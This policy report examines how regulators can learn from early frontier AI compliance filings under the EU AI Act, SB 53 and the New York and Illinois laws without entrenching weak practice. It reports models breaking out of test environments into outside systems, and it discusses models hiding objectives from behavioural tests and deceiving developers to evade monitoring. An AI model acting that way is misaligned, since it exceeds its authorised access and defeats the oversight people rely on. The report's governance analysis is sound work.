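# How regulators can learn from early AI compliance filings without locking in weak practice

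## What do frontier AI developers have to file, and with whom?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them. Since August 2025 in the European Union and January 2026 in California, their developers have had to document how they assess and manage severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers publish some of these documents on their own websites and send others only to a public body. In this report, "filing" means either kind.

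The public bodies that receive the filings know much less than the companies. The companies design most of the safety tests, run them and keep the results, and a regulator may hear of trouble late. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside the test environment. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese business news site Yicai that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learnt of it from a company blog post. For a regulator in this position, the first filings are the best evidence of what developers do. But the companies wrote them before anyone had settled what a good filing contains, and the next company may copy whatever the regulator lets pass. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argued that providers'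 own criteria still partly define what counts as compliance, and even what "frontier" means.

### The European Union

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act sets duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly what others call frontier models. According to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is hard to measure directly, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers. A provider must notify the Commission of such a model without delay.

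Article 55 states its duties in general terms. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU Code). Thirteen independent experts drafted it over three rounds of consultation, appointed by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Only the Code's chapter on safety and security is specific to frontier models. Signing is voluntary, and most of the relevant providers have signed, according to a separate set of answers from the European Commission. Meta refused. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported. The Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations. A company that does not sign must still meet the duties in Article 55 and find another way to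 show that it does. For companies that do sign, the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A signatory must give the AI Office two main documents. The first is the Safety and Security Framework, a standing account of how the company assesses and reduces severe risks across its models. Its core is the company's criteria for accepting a risk, normally set as tiers of model capability that the company defines itself. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company outlines the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It also assigns responsibility within the company and describes any process through which outsiders, including governments, influence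 the decision to go ahead.

The Code therefore specifies the parts of a Framework, while the company sets the values and justifies them. An official can check fairly easily that a tier exists and is measurable. It is much harder to judge whether the tier is set at the right level, and the answer may depend on seeing where other companies have set theirs.

The company must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. Confirmation is the company's internal approval and does not involve the AI Office. The Office must have access to the full text within five business days of confirmation. The company reassesses the Framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the Framework has become inadequate or its staff are not following it. Every update includes a changelog that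 explains how and why the text changed.

The second document, the Model Report, contains the company's case for releasing a particular model. In it, the company justifies in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, sets out the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describes how it decided to proceed. It supports this with its risk estimates and all the evaluation results relevant to them, including how the testers drew out the model's abilities and scored its answers. The company must also describe its safeguards and their limitations, the kinds of attacker its security should withstand, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. If no independent evaluator took part in the testing, the company has to justify that too.

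A regulator may learn the most from items whose wording the company does not control. The Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. It also requires any available reports from the outside evaluators, who control publication of their own findings.

The Model Report is due by the time the model reaches the market. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim version without delay, including its reasons for proceeding. A signatory must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. It must update the report sooner if something materially undermines the original justification, such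 as a serious incident or a marked improvement in testing methods. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the new assessment and report before it releases the change.

The AI Office sees both documents unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions in a Model Report. The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

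Serious incidents have separate, shorter reporting deadlines. A signatory has two days to send a first report after it learns that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

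These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came on the market from that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, and it promised signatories some leniency in the meantime. The AI Omnibus, a later package of amendments, did not change that date. The AI Office can now request documents and information under Article 91 of the Act and evaluate models under Article 92. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that these evaluations can extend to source code. Under Article 93, the Office can require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

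The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Even so, the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", which are discussions with a provider about how well its practices comply. If those discussions don't resolve a concern, the Office may turn to its formal powers, though Wilson Sonsini finds it difficult to predict how it will use them.

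### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so some models fall under the EU's presumption but outside SB 53. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

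The risks covered are also narrower than in the EU. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evading the control of its developer or user.

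A large developer must publish a Framework on its website. It must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks from using models inside the company. The company must review the Framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

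The law sets no standard for what those descriptions should contain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), observed that the bill simply has developers explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could address the use of outside assessors by writing that it uses none. Legislators had earlier considered stronger requirements, but to meet opposition they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed assessments of internal-use risk from the public disclosures.

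Developers must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the day of release. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their Framework. They may put all this in the model card or system card, the technical description that companies usually publish with a model. These requirements are lighter than those for the EU's Model Report, because a summary is enough and developers don't have to attach samples from the tests.

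Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models in-house, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate to the Office. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Much of the definition of an incident requires harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that causes injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

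SB 53 requires the Office to review the incident reports but not the internal-use summaries, and developers do not have to send the Office their Frameworks. The state can enforce consistency between a developer's words and its conduct. A large developer must comply with its own Framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

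### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Legislators in both states took over most of California's text, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, the $500 million revenue line, the definition of catastrophic risk and the ten topics of the Framework. The main differences are these:

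| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; Framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
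| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as substantially harmonized and a national standard in practice, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The first description seems closer for a company drafting one Framework to serve all three states, but the differences matter more for the states' ability to learn from the filings.

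New York's wording is slightly more demanding than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic. More important, the new office can adopt rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting duties, including a duty to send it the Frameworks. The office must also agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than every three months.

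The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* relies on auditors instead. In the version that passed its first chamber, the auditor may see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. It does not have to judge whether the developer chose sensible thresholds, so an unambitious Framework could pass. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must post a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

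### Publication, approval and legal force

Who can learn from a filing depends first on who can read it. California's Frameworks are public, so researchers, journalists and rival companies can compare them, and rivals can copy them. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the original text for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. In the EU, the fullest documents go to the AI Office, which can compare unredacted evidence that outsiders never see. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell what the Office has accepted or point out what it has missed.

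None of the four AI laws makes a developer wait for a regulator to approve its safety case, whereas a company generally needs approval before it can sell a new medicine. Under the EU Code, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the AI Office can step in afterwards. New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence, since no large developer may operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement only has to list names, addresses, owners and contact persons, so it works as a registration. A regulator's silence after a filing is therefore hard to interpret, since officials may have found the document sufficient or may not have studied it yet.

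The texts that set the floor, meaning the least a filing must contain to be acceptable, also differ in legal force. Article 55 and the state laws are binding, and so are any rules an agency adopts under powers granted by a legislature. New York's office has a general power to make such rules. California's Office of Emergency Services may make rules under SB 53 only to recognise federal incident-reporting requirements as equivalent, so raising the floor for Frameworks there is mostly a job for the legislature. Guidance, a regulator's published account of what it expects, is easier to change than a law or a rule and usually not binding in itself. The Commission's guidelines on which models and providers the Act covers are an example.

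Companies choose whether to sign the EU Code, but the European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to it, so the Code carries more weight than ordinary guidance, though it is not a rule. Some of its key terms depend on what the industry currently accepts. The glossary defines "best practice" as whatever providers of such models accept as best at a given time, and SB 53 likewise has developers describe how they take up "industry-consensus best practices". The Code also refers in many places to the state of the art, which may differ from common practice. Still, a weak method that every company uses could satisfy a reader who looks only for consensus.

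The state laws also let the Attorney General seek penalties if a developer breaks the promises in its published Framework. The developer chooses most of those promises itself, so one that writes in generalities takes on very little duty compared with one that commits to specific tests and thresholds, which others can check.

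## What did the first filings show?

Researchers have graded many of the Frameworks that developers publish. Outsiders have to infer the quality of the confidential documents sent to the AI Office from what the Office did after receiving them. The public record also goes back further, because companies made written safety promises to governments two years before any law required them to.

### The White House commitments of 2023

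In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses, and to protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. No one had the job of checking whether they kept these promises.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from outside whether sixteen companies had kept their commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and searched what each company had disclosed up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest,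 at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, had the six highest scores. Scores for the security of model weights were especially poor, averaging 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero in that area.

The eleven companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights. A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments. A company may have good reasons not to disclose its defences, and the commitment made little sense for signatories that hardly develop models. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months. SB 53 and the EU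 Code have since required the companies they cover to report, but they do much less to specify what evidence is enough.

### Grades for twelve Frameworks

Twelve companies published Frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and the EU Code and SB 53 later required such documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They finished shortly before SB 53 took effect, so the grades describe what companies had written by then. At least one of the twelve, OpenAI, has since published a new Framework.

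The study used 65 weighted criteria from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. That paper adapts risk management from fields such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. Under its approach, a company should first state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then choose measurable signs of danger and measurable signs that its safeguards work, and link the two. For example, if a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge passes a set threshold, the safeguards must already have reached a matching threshold. If they can't, the company pauses. A stated tolerance also makes it easier for outsiders to notice when a company later relaxes it.

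The twelve Frameworks did badly by this standard. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling".

| Part of the Framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
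| Treatment of risks (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling matters to a regulator because at least one company has already put each of those practices in writing, so others can't easily call them impractical. It is highest for governance, where other industries offer precedents to follow. A company could fix many of its governance gaps by copying a competitor. For example, Anthropic scored 75 percent for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

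Copying would help less with risk analysis, where even the imaginary company scores only 39 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining the risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero for plans to look for unidentified risks. To address the risk of a model escaping control, companies tended to describe open research instead of safeguards. A regulator that compared these Frameworks only with one another would miss most of these gaps, because almost all the Frameworks share them.

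Some of the wording also leaves a company free to do nothing. Most Frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, often without making clear who makes the final decision. Several measured a model's risk relative to what competitors had released, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let the whole industry lower its standards. They also found commitments that had become weaker or vaguer between versions without a clear explanation. The EU Code now partly addresses this problem by requiring a changelog, and SB 53 by requiring a published justification for material changes.

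The absolute scores depend heavily on the grading criteria, which SaferAI's own researchers helped to write, and the study acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The gap between the median and the ceiling seems more reliable, because it compares companies with what their competitors have already written. It still depends on the graders' judgement, but they published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can identify the passage it thinks they misread.

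### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

Grading a company's Framework shows what the company has promised. Checking whether it kept those promises requires comparing the Framework with what the company does when it releases a model. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has done this twice with OpenAI.

The first dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its older policy on severe risks, requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the "high" threshold and that OpenAI had apparently released it without the required safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed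 to the safety report it had issued with the model, which explained that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

OpenAI clarified its Framework in a document about the model whose release was in question, and the clarification made the release compliant. OpenAI may well have intended this reading all along. Still, a company that calls a narrower reading a clarification can argue that it has changed nothing and so owes no justification under SB 53.

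In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators. Its headings take "systemic risk acceptance determination" from the EU Code and "critical safety incident" from SB 53. OpenAI described the document as applying the relevant parts of its wider approach to specific regulatory obligations, and said it expected to update the document as models and rules develop.

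The new Framework is more specific than most of those that SaferAI graded. In it, OpenAI says it will assess each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The model receives a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own safeguards. OpenAI then made three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the system cards for these releases mentioned the tiers or had a section corresponding to any of the four categories.

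The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that the law lets companies choose their own rules and then requires them to follow them. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices align with particular legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the older policy, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level, which applies to a model that can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own.

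OpenAI can therefore say that it assessed cyber risk and reported the work under another heading. This defence is weaker for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk, so nothing in it could replace the missing tier. SB 53 covers loss of control, and the Hugging Face break-in had come to light only two months earlier.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, but a reader of the system cards cannot tell whether it did. It is also legally unclear how far a document that "explains" a company's practices commits it to new ones. California's Attorney General, and then a court, would have to decide that.

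The allegation was possible only because OpenAI had been specific. Anyone can see when a system card lacks a number from one to three.

### What the AI Office asked for

In Europe, the first sign of incomplete filings came from a simpler document, the summary of training data that the AI Act requires developers to publish. Many had provided only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In August 2026 the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that it had contacted developers that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions. After a year of cooperative supervision, some developers had evidently still not completed a standard form.

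The AI Office's requests of 24 August also covered safety. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that the Office now expected companies to have their documentation ready and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

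Signatories of the EU Code should already have covered most of this in their Frameworks and Model Reports. The Office may have asked again because their answers were too thin. It may also have been writing to companies that had not signed the Code, or have wanted to use a formal request because companies are legally required to reply and can be fined if they ignore a second request. Virkkunen also said the Office had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. The Office therefore has formal written answers from some companies and the results of private conversations with others, so the companies will be harder to compare.

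The summer's security incidents, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, led to more pointed questions. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google later reported that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials it treated as within the scope of the exercise.

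OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin summarises in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). This is the clearest known case of the Office finding a developer's documents inadequate, but they may not have been the companies' regular filings, and the public does not know what was missing from them.

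The European Commission's questions give some indication of what the filings showed. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise on the AI Act, that the Commission had asked in its first requests whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission had called the special meeting to discuss loss-of-control incidents and whether people can still monitor advanced models. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

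The question about the number of incidents is the most revealing, because a regulator with a complete set of incident reports would need to ask it only if it doubted the reports or wanted to know about events that companies had no duty to report. The second reason is plausible, since Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

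By early December the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month or in January, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The companies may have a strong defence, because the AI Act exempts research and the models escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the companies' defence succeeds, the Office will have less power to demand answers about the stage of development when all these incidents happened.

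### Why a good document is weak evidence of safety

Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they state that written commitments may not reflect what a company does. A company with careful engineers would score badly if its policy writer was careless, while careless engineering would not lower the score of a company with a thorough policy. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework would probably earn marks for its tiers, whether or not anyone at the company uses them.

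The incidents of 2026 also showed that a high grade did not mean a company could contain its models during a test. Models from OpenAI, which had come first in the White House scoring, and Anthropic, which had come first in SaferAI's, broke into other organisations' systems. The incidents don't show that good paperwork makes companies less safe. These two companies develop some of the most capable models and test them hard, so they have more opportunities for this kind of accident, and they disclosed theirs.

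Much of what decides whether a model is safe also happens before anyone writes the filing, when someone at the company settles what "safe" means, which test result counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena argues that providers don't have to disclose these as decisions, so the AI Office could have full access to the test results without seeing the decisions behind them. The EU's Model Report partly addresses this, but its reader still relies mostly on the company's own account. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on self-declarations. Uuk reports that they asked for the capacity to verify companies' claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

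Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that even if a regulator had that capacity and could repeat every test, this would not be enough to verify the claims that matter most. Nearly all current safety tests are behavioural, meaning testers give the model tasks and observe what it does. But laws and filings increasingly cover properties that may not show in behaviour, such as whether a model has hidden objectives. If a model conceals an objective whenever it is tested, its results will look the same as those of a model with no hidden objective.

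Suppose an official thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and suppose a model without one always passes the test. If a model with a hidden objective also always passes, the chance remains 5 percent after any number of tests. If the test catches such a model half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 2.6 percent. The value of the test depends on how often it catches a model that is trying to hide something, and a filing that lists only passes does not contain that figure.

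Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. For 21 laws and other governance instruments, they also compared the access to a model that the claims would require with the access outside evaluators can usually get. The levels of access ranged from observing outputs, through reading documentation and partial access to internals, to full access. They found a gap for Article 55 of the AI Act that better access arrangements could close, and one for SB 53 that outside evaluators cannot close with the tools now in wide use.

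The rating for SB 53 seems harsh, because the law requires developers only to describe their approach, not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. The paper does accept that a company can comply with a law even if nobody can verify the company's claims. The paper also treats SB 53 as having dropped the civil penalties of an earlier bill, although the law does contain penalties. Neither the rating nor the point about penalties affects the central argument about what tests can show, which applies to any filing that claims a model would not try to escape or deceive.

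As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. In one set of experiments they cite, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. These methods require access to the model's weights or internal activity, which outside evaluators don't normally have under current law. Seth and Sankarapu accept that the methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

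They also accept that behavioural tests are adequate for many narrower claims, including that a model has a certain ability. A model that completes an advanced cyberattack in a test has that ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have drawn it out. A regulator can therefore put more trust in OpenAI's finding that Astra is capable of autonomous attacks than in its finding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI used the second finding to justify a release without the extra safeguards.

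## How does a weak first filing become the standard?

OpenAI's argument that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy was decisive for only one release. A weak argument does more damage if other companies copy it, officials get used to it and a court eventually treats it as normal. The result is lock-in, where an early practice remains accepted even though people know of a better one. Research on lock-in, most of it from other fields, points to several separate causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

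### Copying when nobody knows the answer

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow alike partly because they imitate one another when they are unsure what works. They tend to copy organisations that look successful or legitimate, whether or not the practice is good. A lawyer drafting a company's first Framework can't look up what the AI Office or California's Attorney General will accept, but can read what Anthropic and OpenAI have published. Copying also offers some protection, since a regulator would find it awkward to punish one company for a method that ten others use.

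Company practice influenced the rules before anyone filed under them. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cites "industry best practice" and providers' experience among its sources, along with research and international approaches. The drafters had little choice, because the companies had most of the practical experience, but as a result the companies' early habits helped shape the Code that the AI Office now uses to assess their filings.

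A regulator can weaken the urge to copy by reducing uncertainty, even if it doesn't know which method is best. It can name common methods that fall short, such as measuring a model's risk against whatever competitors have already released, a practice that SaferAI's graders found in several Frameworks. If the regulator says nothing about a published Framework, other companies may conclude that it is safe to copy.

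### The cost of changing course

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s that if a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, early chance events can decide which technology wins, and the winner may be the worse one. Suppose one testing method is worth 10 points to a company, plus one point for every other company already using it, because shared methods make results easier to compare. A better method is worth 12 points plus the same bonus. If three companies have adopted the first method and none the second, the next company gets 13 points from the first and 12 from the second, so it chooses the worse method, as does every company after it. The political scientist Paul Pierson extended this reasoning to political institutions, where people adapt to an arrangement and then have reasons to defend it.

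A developer that adopts a method builds tests around it, trains staff and signs contracts with outside evaluators. Officials write checklists for it, and auditors in Illinois will probably do the same from 2028. Some of the money spent on this work can't be recovered, so it shouldn't affect a decision to switch methods, though it often does. But rebuilding everything for a new method would require new spending, and results from the new tests may not be comparable with the old ones.

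*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses the history of the internet to explain why early choices persist. The internet's designers built the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. Early warnings included a 1976 article that counted 339 computer-related crimes in 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and a graduate student's 1988 worm that compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. A court convicted the student, but policymakers kept responding to single incidents without changing the network's structure. By the time commercial providers and many others depended on the network, the flaws had "effectively become locked in".

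The comparison with the internet probably exaggerates the problem for filings. Computers on a network need compatible protocols, whereas one company can rewrite its Framework without breaking anyone else's. Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge that AI developers, unlike those who built the internet, may be able to test systems in isolation and have more control over their release.

Their tobacco example is closer because it concerns a disclosure. The first US regulation of the industry, in 1966, required cigarette packs to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for a single line, and they knew far more about the risks than it conveyed. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the weak warning held back larger changes in smoking.

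California's experts recommended that disclosure duties follow "clear standards developed by policymakers". Legislators wrote SB 53 to implement the experts' report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, yet they left the content of disclosures to the companies. The experts had expected early choices of this kind to last.

It is easiest to replace a method before companies, evaluators and auditors have built their processes around it. A regulator that expects to replace a method can say so at the start, so that nobody invests in it as if it were permanent.

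### First impressions

Reviewers with no investment to protect can still come to accept a weak standard through anchoring, the tendency to judge later cases by the first figure or example one sees, even if it is a poor guide. An official who has read ten Frameworks that call risks "severe" or "acceptable" without numbers may think an eleventh is excellent because it contains one rough estimate.

The evidence for this comes from other settings. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), a study of US employment cases, cites experiments that found anchoring in judges. It explains that deliberate reasoning can correct a quick first judgement, but that this takes time, effort and motivation, and people under time pressure are less likely to do it. A small office with many long technical documents to review seems likely to make the same error.

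The simplest protection is to write down the grading criteria before reading the filings. SaferAI's graders did something close to this by taking their criteria from risk management in other industries, and even the best Framework scored only 34 percent. It would have looked outstanding if they had compared it only with the other eleven. Criteria from outside the industry can also be wrong, but their errors don't come from the documents under review. A regulator can also have two officials read the filings in different orders and compare their scores to see whether the order made a difference.

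### When courts accept the company's idea of compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how a legal system can take its idea of compliance from the organisations it regulates. She called this legal endogeneity, because part of the law's meaning comes from within those organisations. Her evidence concerns workplace discrimination in the United States. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned it but left unclear what employers had to do to comply.

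Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, found that the civil rights laws put pressure on employers to look fair, and that formal grievance procedures for non-union employees spread as a result. She compared how quickly organisations adopted such protections and found that employers were more susceptible to the pressure if they were close to the public sector, had many employees or had a separate personnel department. Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999), in *The endogeneity of legal regulation*, studied how the courts responded. Employers and personnel professionals had come to share a plausible account of what would satisfy the law, which was to have procedures modelled on the public legal system. Courts then recognised those procedures, which gave employers a legal reason to have them.

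Krieger and her co-authors studied this recognition in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of "structure", such as antidiscrimination policies and formal evaluations. A judge "deferred" to a structure by treating it as evidence against discrimination without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. In one case, under an employer's harassment policy, the employee had to complain first to her supervisor, who was the man she accused. The court acknowledged the defect but still ruled for the employer, stating that "any reasonable policy will do".

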